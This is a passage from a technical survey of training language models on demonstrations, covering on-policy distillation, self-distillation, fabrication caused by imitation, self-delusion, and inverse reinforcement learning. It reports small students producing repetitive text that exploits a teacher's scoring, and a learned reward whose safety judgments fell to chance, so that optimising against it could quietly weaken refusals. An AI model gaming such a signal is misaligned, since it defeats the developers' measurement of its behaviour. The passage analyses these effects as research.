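*MiniLLM* (Gu et al., 2023) uses reverse KL because a small student cannot cover everything a large teacher might write. It also gives each token credit for the log ratios of all later tokens, since an early choice affects what comes after it. Summing these ratios favoured short responses, to the point where students wrote nothing, so *MiniLLM* averages them over the remaining length. Small students also produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly, so *MiniLLM* samples each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student.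 Thinking Machines Lab omits the credit for later tokens because it found no benefit from it in practice.

Thinking Machines Lab also calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But the repeated phrases in MiniLLM show that text can be likely under the teacher and still be bad. Even a good teacher may well assign the highest probability to repeating a phrase that has already appeared ten times.

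On-policy distillation spread after the Qwen team used it for Qwen3 in 2025. Their fine-tuned model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab then used distillation to raise a similar student model from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. Extrapolating from a trend, it estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to do the same. A developer without a good teacher model must also train one.

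*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* lists MiMo and GLM-5 as later models trained with on-policy distillation. When a developer combines several specialist models, as in DeepSeek-V4, the training program can send each prompt to the teacher for its subject, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. By July 2026, LMSYS (2026) was describing on-policy distillation as a standard component of the training framework Miles.

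### Teachers that the student can and cannot copy

Zhang and colleagues asked whether this success comes from preventing compounding errors. SFT matched on-policy distillation in their tests with a representable teacher. In each test, the teacher was the student's own base model after GRPO training. The base models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for Countdown, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for GSM8K, and a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for DeepScaleR, a collection of harder mathematics problems.

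The researchers then changed the source of the demonstrations. On Countdown they used the dataset's own solutions, and on GSM8K they used responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. These demonstrations were more often correct but made worse training data. After SFT, the student now performed well below its demonstrator. Training on the GSM8K demonstrations also lowered the student's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 for demonstrations from the representable teacher.

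These results complicate the comparison by Thinking Machines Lab, which changed the teacher as well as the method. The SFT data came from QwQ-32B, while the distillation run used Qwen3-8B, a model of the student's own size and family, as the teacher. SFT on Qwen3-8B's responses might have closed much of the gap.

### Why demonstrations can hide the answer the student needs

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why fixed demonstrations may fail with a teacher that the student cannot represent. Let π* be the best policy available to the student. Their coverage coefficient is

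C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_T(y | x) over all prompts and responses

If the best student always gives some answer that the teacher gives once in a hundred responses, C is at least 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from N demonstrations, there are problems on which its shortfall is at least of order

min( 1, C · log|Π| / N )

They construct such a problem with three possible responses to each prompt, of which any student policy can produce only the second and third. The teacher nearly always gives the first, which is correct. With probability 1/C it instead gives the second or third, whichever is also correct for that prompt. A demonstration of the first response therefore contains no information about which of the other two the student should give. An example might be a teacher that solves a problem in a single dense step and a small student that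 needs a longer solution, which the teacher seldom writes out.

With ten prompts, |Π| is 2¹⁰ and log|Π| is about 6.9. If C is 100, then 10,000 demonstrations contain about 100 useful ones, and the bound is of order 0.07. With C = 1, 100 demonstrations would give the same value. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the response, since each response is one decision.

Online feedback solves the constructed problem easily. The student gives its second response and asks what probability the teacher assigns it. If the probability is zero, the third response must be correct. The student's participation isn't essential here, because a developer who had saved the teacher's probabilities for all three responses with each demonstration would also know the answer. For long responses, saved probabilities cover only single-token departures from the teacher's text, so asking the teacher about the student's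 own text becomes more valuable.

Online learning has its own coverage problem. In the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove, the probability under the base model (the student before training) replaces the teacher's probability in the ratio. This is an improvement if the base model already writes some good responses. If it almost never does, there are few responses worth scoring, so developers run SFT first. The guarantee covers a simplified algorithm that samples only from the base model and penalises uncertain estimates. It also assumes a bounded signal, whereas a log-probability can fall without limit.

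### When the teacher's feedback leads to good answers

A teacher's probabilities reflect style as well as quality, and a student can remain far from its teacher in style while doing nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The two models' accuracy on AIME differed by about 5 percentage points, but the distributions of their response lengths differed by at least 30, and their use of the word "wait" by 29.

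To describe when such differences are harmless, Zhang and colleagues divide the teacher's signal into three parts:

f(π_T(y | x)) = α · r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

Here f is usually the logarithm, r is the true reward, α measures how strongly the signal follows it, and b depends only on the prompt. The remainder h contains everything else that the teacher favours, such as brevity. Consider all the student policies whose average signal is within ε of the best. If none of them gains more than δ over π* through h, each has a true reward of at least

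π*'s reward − (ε + δ)/α

The condition can hold either because the teacher's preferences closely match the reward, so that h is small, or because h is large but concerns something the student cannot exploit. For example, a teacher might favour short proofs, but this does no harm if every student that solves the problem needs a long proof.

A geometric example illustrates the second case. A response is a point in the plane, and it earns a reward of 1 if its vertical coordinate is at least zero. The teacher's responses scatter around (−2, 2) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so its expected reward is 0.977. One student can centre its responses only on the vertical axis. It gets closest to the teacher at (0, 2), where its expected reward is also 0.977. Another student can centre its responses only on the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. It gets closest to the teacher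 at (0, 0), where its expected reward is 0.5. It could have earned nearly 1 by moving far up the diagonal, away from the teacher.

The example shows when imitation works, but not when online imitation beats SFT. For two such distributions with equal spread, forward and reverse KL are both half the squared distance between the centres, so SFT with unlimited demonstrations would bring each student to the same place as online imitation.

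Zhang and colleagues also tested the condition on language models, using a set-up from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepScaleR experiment, and both teachers had 7 billion parameters. On average over three runs, distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The researchers estimated (ε + δ)/α from 162 saved versions of the student, and the estimate was lower for Skywork at every ε.

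This result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. There were only two teachers, and the estimate uses the students' measured accuracy, so it explains the result afterwards instead of predicting it. The experiment also has no SFT comparison. None of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues trains the same student with both SFT and online imitation from a teacher it cannot represent. They show that SFT can fail with such a teacher and that online imitation can help with some teachers. It is still an inference that online imitation would have prevented those failures, supported mainly by the theory and by developers' reports.

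### What the method requires

People cannot act as teachers in on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probability for each token. A contractor can write or correct an answer, but cannot state the probability of "blue" after "The color of the sky is", let alone the probability of every token in a long response. Companies that sell access to a model may also return only its text. Comparing the teacher's and student's token probabilities directly also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. Adversarial imitation can work without the probabilities, but it requires training a judge.

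The harder requirement for alignment is a teacher that already behaves well. On-policy distillation can transfer good behavior from a large model to a small one, or from several specialists to one model, but someone must first align the teacher by other means. A teacher that flatters users will reward flattery, token by token. Even a well-behaved teacher may give poor feedback on text unlike anything it would write, and the student's worst responses are the most likely to be that unfamiliar.

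### Using the model as its own teacher

Work from 2026 uses ordinary demonstrations without a separate teacher. A model often performs better with an example in its prompt, so the same model can act as both teacher and student if only the teacher receives the demonstration. Context distillation is a precedent for this idea. Askell and colleagues used it in 2021 to train the effect of an alignment prompt into a model, according to *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026).

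Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher the question and a demonstrated answer, and ask it to respond in its own way, including its reasoning. The student sees only the question x and writes a response, which the teacher scores. With c for the demonstration, training minimises

KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

The formula uses reverse KL, as in the theory, but forward KL at each token worked best in practice. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

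On a tool-use task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% as the teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt. The 100% is weak evidence by itself because the demonstration contains the correct tool call, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found them all valid. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. The prompt thus turns someone else's answer into one the model might have written, which should help if SFT fails because of unrepresentable demonstrations.

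Self-distillation beat SFT on tool use, science questions and medical questions, and the model lost less of its earlier ability. In another test, Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, SFT reached 80% and self-distillation 98%. Self-distillation also helped when the demonstrations gave answers without reasoning. On the medical task, SFT on such demonstrations lowered the score of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%.

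On tool use, SFT on the teacher's responses did better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than the on-policy version. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the on-policy version's advantage to compounding errors in SFT. Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage with a teacher the student could represent. The two results need not conflict, because a student without the demonstration may be unable to match a teacher that has it.

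Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points, respectively. The method had difficulty teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it didn't already do so, which suggests that it may also work poorly when good conduct differs greatly from how the model already behaves. None of these experiments trained a model to be more helpful or to refuse harmful requests.

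The students also picked up phrases that made sense only for the teacher. Some began their answers with "Based on the text..." when their prompt contained no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these openings, though Shenfeld and colleagues describe this fix as a heuristic.

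## When the demonstrator knows things the model does not

The stray "Based on the text..." openings in self-distillation appeared because the student imitated a teacher that had a text the student lacked. Ordinary demonstrations create the same problem whenever their writer uses something missing from the prompt, such as a search engine, a textbook or unwritten reasoning. SFT trains the model to act as if it had this information. More demonstrations of the same kind or a more capable student do not reliably solve this, because the problem remains even if the model predicts the demonstrator as well as the visible text allows.

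### Copying an answer without its source

Suppose a contractor receives a question about when a certain bridge opened, looks up the answer and writes "1934". The contractor follows a sensible rule, which is to check a source and state the date it gives. The demonstration contains only the question and the date. Let s be the visible text, h the hidden information and π_D the demonstrator's policy. The best prediction of the demonstrator's action from s alone is

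π(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) · π_D(a | s, h), summed over all possible h

Suppose the model knows only that the bridge dates from the 1930s and finds the ten years equally likely. It minimizes its expected loss by giving each year a probability of 0.1, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. When it answers, it names a single year as confidently as the contractor did and is wrong nine times in ten. The contractor never hedged, so giving "some time in the 1930s" a probability of 0.9 and dividing the rest equally among the years would raise the loss to about 4.6.

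Leo Gao described this mechanism in the 2021 essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Sampling from the formula above is equivalent to guessing the hidden information and then acting as if one had observed it. Gao points out that the model gives no sign that anything is missing. The model also learns to ask too few questions when the demonstrator knows more than it does and seldom needs to ask, and it learns to ask for information it does not need when the demonstrator knows less.

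A model can memorise the date a bridge was built, because the date never changes, but no number of old demonstrations can teach it this morning's weather or a user's medical history. Other hidden information is harmless. A contractor may have private reasons for choosing one of several correct proofs, and a model can write a correct proof without knowing them. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model should aim for a correct answer rather than copy the demonstrator's distribution. It shows that maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, can fail when the rule for correctness is simple but the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers is complex.

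### The argument that imitation teaches fabrication

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk in 2023 in which he argued that behaviour cloning teaches models to make things up. Based on the account by The Decoder, a news site, the argument has six steps:

1. Pretraining stores facts in the model, in something like a graph of knowledge.
2. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use this graph.
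3. If the model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a demonstration with that answer teaches it to state what it knows.
4. If it does not know the title of the film about Han Solo, a demonstration with the answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing.
5. The people who write demonstrations do not know which facts the model has, so they write both kinds.
6. The habit of answering without knowing carries over to other questions.

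On this account, demonstrations can cause false answers even if every one of them is correct. This conclusion depends heavily on an implicit last step, that the model learns to fabricate rather than simply memorising "Solo".

Schulman recommended demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model when to do each of these. This remedy requires that the model can tell whether it knows something, which he thought models could do for simple questions.

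### Experiments with known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sampled 170 of the model's answers per question for many factual questions, and classified a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

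The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, which supports the claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it has. Its accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had become harmful. A simple equation fits the accuracy, in percent, throughout training:

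accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Training on unknown facts alone did the most damage. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% at the fiftieth pass. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general habit of answering without a basis in its knowledge.

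Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different explanation, that new facts interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations. They trained models on invented facts about places with either plausible names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". They reasoned that both kinds of name should be equally harmful if the damage came from a habit of answering without knowledge. The plausible names made the model forget real facts, increasingly so as their number grew, while the codes did almost no harm even with a million new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

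This is good evidence about forgetting, but Schulman's argument is about questions the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. The codes also look so unlike real names that a model might learn to answer freely about codes without doing the same for cities.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), which is more directly relevant to the argument, reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in its unfamiliar training examples. It is therefore plausible both that interference damages a model's existing knowledge and that imitation affects how it responds when it lacks the answer.

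### Fitting demonstrations to the model's knowledge

If imitation determines how a model responds to unfamiliar questions, a developer can change those responses by changing the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Trained on the original dataset, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. Trained on the modified dataset, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

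Developers can also remove facts the model does not know, but they can filter too strictly. Training only on facts that the model always got right gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on facts that it got right with only some prompts.

Filtering is harder for long responses because they mix known and unknown claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Recall Rewrite. An assistant model splits each demonstration into claims and writes five questions about every factual claim. The pretrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one. The assistant model then rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

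Becker and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,468 conversations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. They compared their method with two earlier ones. FLAME uses the pretrained model's own answers as demonstrations for factual prompts, and UNIT-cut removes claims the model has little confidence in.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
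|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

By these figures, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims from the model's output, along with 2,500 supported ones. UNIT-cut removed fewer than 3,000 unsupported claims but almost no supported ones, so the better method depends on how harmful a false claim is. Nearly all of Recall Rewrite's refusals were about people for whom the ordinary SFT model had fabricated claims, but on a broader benchmark it also refused to discuss some well-known subjects.

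FLAME did not help here, probably because a pretrained model's own answers contain errors. An earlier experiment by its developers resembles the case of the contractor and the bridge. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers trained a model on responses that a pretrained model wrote with and without access to retrieved documents, and the responses written with the documents made the trained model less factual.

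Other methods change the training rather than the demonstrations. *PRISM* (2026) describes one, SEAL, that lets the model reject a target it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, saved after one pass over known facts. The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. The penalty protects existing knowledge, but the model still trains on answers it could not have produced on its own, so it may still learn to guess.

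### Treating a guess as evidence

A guess can lead to more errors once it is part of the context. In the demonstrations, a date in a response came from a source, so it was good evidence about the subject. A date the model guessed looks the same but isn't evidence. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. After writing the name, the model may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

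*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The training data record the expert's choice and the contents of the box, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these data opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because every recorded choice led to one.

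The location of the prize, θ, is a confounder, meaning a hidden cause that affects both the choice and its outcome. The expert's choice a is evidence about θ, but the model's own choice is not:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) when the expert chose
P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) when the model chose

In the mathematics of causation, do(a) means that something other than the usual causes determined the action. A sequence model trained on the expert's record learns only the upper formula and applies it to its own actions.

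Another example from Ortega and colleagues shows how a model that treats its own choices as the expert's can draw the wrong conclusion from experience. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, its probability that machine 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33, despite the loss. If it uses only the outcome, the probability falls to 0.08. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs for each method. The model that learned from its own choices settled on the wrong machine in two runs, while the model that used only outcomes found the best machine in all three.

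How much this matters for language models is uncertain. Ortega and colleagues expect little effect when the visible text reveals most of the hidden information. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier wrong answers lead to more errors, which is consistent with self-delusion but also has other explanations.

The proposed fix is "counterfactual teaching". The model chooses an action, which stays in the context, and an expert who knows the hidden information says what they would have done. Training then makes the expert's action more likely. In the bridge example, a contractor who has looked up the date would read the model's "1936" and write a correction after it. After many corrections, the model would learn that its own dates are unreliable.

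This procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but hidden information causes self-delusion even in a perfect predictor. A fixed set of demonstrations is not enough to correct this, because once the model departs from a record, the rest of that record no longer applies, and another record that begins with the same action may have been produced using different hidden information.

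Douglas and colleagues show that the expert is unnecessary if the model can observe the results of its actions. They imagine a stock trader with private information who makes a profit on every recorded trade. A model that copies the trades without having the information will predict a profit from anything it does. If it then trains on its own trades, half of which lose money, it learns that its choices do not predict a profit. They prove that repeating this retraining removes self-delusion, and demonstrate the effect in simple games.

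Text does not show whether a date in it is correct, so someone or something has to check. Reinforcement learning can use the result of the check as a reward. If a correct year earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages −0.8 points when it names a year, so it does better to say "I don't know". If a wrong year also earned 0, guessing would score better.

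### Style without ability

Schulman predicted that small models trained on the output of larger ones, as Alpaca was, would learn to follow instructions but also to fabricate more. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tested this kind of training in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters at first found the resulting models competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy.

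Experiments in distilling reasoning have since shown that imitation can transfer more than style. Wu and colleagues found that SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved a small model's mathematics far more than SFT on ordinary worked solutions did. Zhang and colleagues examined a distilled student that came close to its teacher's accuracy on AIME. A written chain of thought puts some of the demonstrator's hidden information into the text, and the student can learn to carry out the same steps.

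This works only for answers that the student can derive. The student cannot work out a bridge's opening date by reasoning, and a trace that includes "I recall that it opened in 1934" would train it to claim a memory it does not have.

### Demonstrations that never show when to hold back

The choice of demonstrations can also hide information. If every example shows the same action, the examples don't teach the model when that action is appropriate. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues found an extreme case in mathematics in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). They removed one condition at a time from true theorems and kept 4,707 of the resulting false statements. For each one, a program can check whether a proposed counterexample works.

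They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 false statements paired with counterexamples, then trained it further using GRPO, with rewards from the checking program. They also tested each version on 347 true theorems, for which the correct response is that no counterexample exists. Neither training stage included true theorems.

| Model | Valid counterexamples to false statements | True theorems recognised, training prompt | True theorems recognised, true-or-false prompt |
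|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| After SFT | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| After GRPO, partial credit | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| After GRPO, no partial credit | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The original model was poor at recognising true theorems, mainly because it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. With the true-or-false prompt, it called only 2.6% of them false, compared with 70% after SFT. Given a true theorem about the limits of continuous functions, the fine-tuned model offered the textbook sequence xⁿ as a counterexample, though it violates one of the theorem's conditions. The collapse to 0.00 under the training prompt occurred in all four Qwen training runs and both Gemma-3-4B runs.

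Zouak and colleagues argue that this is not general forgetting, because accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 0.13 to 0.55 after SFT. Much of that gain came from learning the required answer format, and accuracy on GSM8K did not improve. Still, the model lost one ability while keeping its general competence. The demonstrator knew that every statement was false, but this information was never in the prompts, and the model learned to behave as if statements were always false.

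The two versions of GRPO used different rewards. One gave partial credit: a failed counterexample that met all the remaining conditions earned 0.35, while answering that none existed earned −0.20, so the model had an incentive to always propose something. The other version gave both responses 0, and only an answer the program could not read earned −1. Without partial credit, the model gave up on 10% of the false statements, compared with 2% with partial credit and none after SFT.

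These incentives explain why partial credit did worse, but they do not fully explain why the other version recognised so many true theorems. That version never trained on a true theorem and never earned a point for saying that no counterexample existed. Its advantage was also consistent only under the training prompt. With the true-or-false prompt, partial credit did better in one of the four runs.

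The study does not show that the repair requires reinforcement learning. A developer could instead add true theorems to the demonstrations, each paired with the response that no counterexample exists. Zouak and colleagues left out this comparison, reasoning that it would change the data and remove the effect they wanted to study. Adding the theorems would be much faster, since SFT took less than five minutes and each reinforcement learning run took about nine hours.

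## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The reinforcement learning that fixed the counterexample model needed a program to check each answer. No program can check whether a letter is tactful, and a developer's only evidence of what makes such a letter good may be a collection of good ones. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from these examples that would explain why the demonstrator wrote them.

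SFT copies the demonstrator without inferring a reward, but a developer can use a reward to score new responses and to continue training on prompts that have no demonstrations. Inferring the reward is difficult because many different rewards explain the same demonstrations.

### Two rewards that explain the same policy

Suppose a demonstrator's answers are always correct and polite. Either of these rewards could explain them.

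| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but rude | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but polite | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two rewards both score correct, polite answers highest, but Reward 1 scores a rude correct answer above a polite wrong one, and Reward 2 does the reverse. A policy that maximises either reward gives only correct and polite answers, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two. The choice between them matters when a developer uses best-of-n sampling with a weaker model and none of the n responses is both correct and polite. Reward 1 then selects a rude correct answer, and Reward 2 a polite wrong one. A reward of zero for every response also fits the demonstrations, since every policy maximises it.

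Moving reward between tokens, as described earlier, does not change the best policy, but it matters when using the reward to identify which token in a response was good.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

A demonstrator whose answers vary reveals more. If they are sometimes rude but correct and almost never polite but wrong, Reward 1 explains their behaviour better. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses this information. It describes behaviour by a set of features, which for text might include a response's length or whether it contains an apology, and looks for a policy whose average features match the demonstrator's. Many policies match, so the method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most varied one, to assume as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond the averages.

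This turns out to be a maximum likelihood problem in disguise. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues cites a theorem that links it to the following one. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features and that a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward, then find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For language models, a neural network replaces the weighted sum, and the starting model supplies the probabilities that the reward modifies:

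π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

RLHF has the same ideal solution, but there the developer knows r and looks for π. Here the developer has samples from the demonstrator's policy and looks for r. Rearranging the formula for two responses A and B to one prompt gives

r(A) − r(B) = β · [ log(π_D(A) / π_D(B)) − log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) ]

If the demonstrator answers "blue" four times as often as "grey", the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, then the inferred reward for "blue" is log 4, or about 1.39, higher than for "grey". With β = 0.1, the gap is 0.14. If the starting model makes "blue" four times as likely as "grey", the gap is zero. The inferred rewards therefore depend on assumptions about β and the starting model that the demonstrations cannot confirm. If each prompt has only one demonstration, the data do not show these ratios directly,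 so the reward model has to generalise from other prompts.

### Training the reward and the policy in turn

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, turned this idea into a training method for language models. Siliang Zeng is the first author of both this paper and the tutorial. The method has two levels:

- Upper level: choose the reward r that maximises the average of log π_r(y | x) over the demonstrations.
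- Lower level: π_r is the policy that earns the most reward under r, minus a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref.

With β = 1, log π_r(y | x) equals log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) − log Z(x). The first term does not depend on the reward model's parameters. Since Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)) over all responses, the gradient of log Z(x) is the average of ∇r over the policy's own responses. The gradient for the upper level is therefore

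average over demonstrations of ∇r − average over the current model's responses of ∇r

Each update to the reward model raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the language model's current responses. The two effects cancel on average when those responses match the demonstrations in every respect the reward model can measure.

In practice, the training alternates between two steps:

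1. The current model answers the demonstration prompts. The reward model trains on the resulting pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the demonstration as the winner.
2. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher, with the KL penalty.

The gradient above corresponds to maximising the difference between the two scores, but Zeng and colleagues point out in their tutorial that this difference can grow without limit. The Bradley–Terry loss levels off once the demonstration scores much higher than the model's output. This reward model is similar to the discriminator in adversarial imitation, which also learns to separate demonstrations from a model's output.

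If the reward could be any function, the procedure would be an indirect form of SFT. Both methods maximise the likelihood of the same demonstrations, and the lower level excludes almost no policies, because every policy is optimal for some reward, namely the log ratio of its probabilities to the starting model's. Any advantage over SFT must come from practical limits. A reward learned on some prompts may transfer to others better than a policy does, or the KL penalty may prevent overfitting.

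Zeng and colleagues also argue in both works that behaviour cloning's errors grow with the square of the response length, and that inverse reinforcement learning would avoid this. The bounds by Foster and colleagues described earlier weaken this argument for responses that earn a single score. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

### Results with an inferred reward

In the first experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 10,000 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model as demonstrations. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the demonstrator's in 24% of comparisons after SFT and 33% after training on the inferred reward. The inferred reward also agreed increasingly well with human judgments not used in its training. But the demonstrator had already been trained with RLHF, so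 human preferences had shaped the summaries from which the method inferred its reward.

The second experiment used UltraChat, a set of multi-turn conversations generated with a language model, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat. MT-Bench rates answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so guessing would give about 50%. The researchers scored responses by their log-probability for the SFT model and by the implicit reward for SPIN, a simpler method explained below.

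| | MT-Bench | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.37 | 55.91% | 62.15% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 | 43.80% | 61.66% |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 | 38.89% | 52.04% |
| Inferred reward, round 1 | 6.33 | 68.45% | 50.16% |
| Inferred reward, round 2 | 6.60 | 69.78% | 48.92% |

So the demonstrations contained information that SFT had not fully used. The average score on six standard benchmarks also rose, from 60.03% to 62.76%. Most of that gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while the score on general knowledge fell slightly.

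The safety scores are worrying for alignment. As the inferred reward got better at judging conversation and reasoning, it became no better than guessing at which of two responses was safer. UltraChat is designed to teach models to follow instructions, so it may contain few examples from which the reward model could learn that a refusal can be the better response. A developer who optimised a model against this reward could weaken its refusals without seeing it in the model's MT-Bench scores.

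The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues reprints the MT-Bench scores, so its figures are not an independent replication. It adds an experiment that trains one reward model on both demonstrations and preference data. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback preference data averaged 71.15% on RewardBench. Adding UltraChat demonstrations as preferred responses, with the language model's own responses as the rejected ones, raised the average to 72.63%. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, while the safety score hardly changed from about 64%.

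### The reward implied by an SFT model

Training a reward model and running reinforcement learning in every round is expensive. Inverse soft-Q learning, or IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the two models with a single function Q(s, a). It stands for the reward of an action plus the value of the state that follows. That value includes a bonus for entropy, which gives it a convenient form:

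V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions a

The best policy is then π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). A language model converts its logits to probabilities by the same formula, so its logits can serve as Q. They also imply a reward for each token:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(next state)

Without a penalty on the size of rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the demonstrator's total reward minus the best value attainable from the prompt:

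J = average over demonstrations of Σₜ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀)

Li and colleagues show that this is the SFT objective. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), each term in the sum equals log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). Added up over the response, the values cancel in pairs and leave V(s₀) minus the value of the finished response. If that last value is zero, the remaining V(s₀) cancels against the one subtracted at the end:

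J = average over demonstrations of Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

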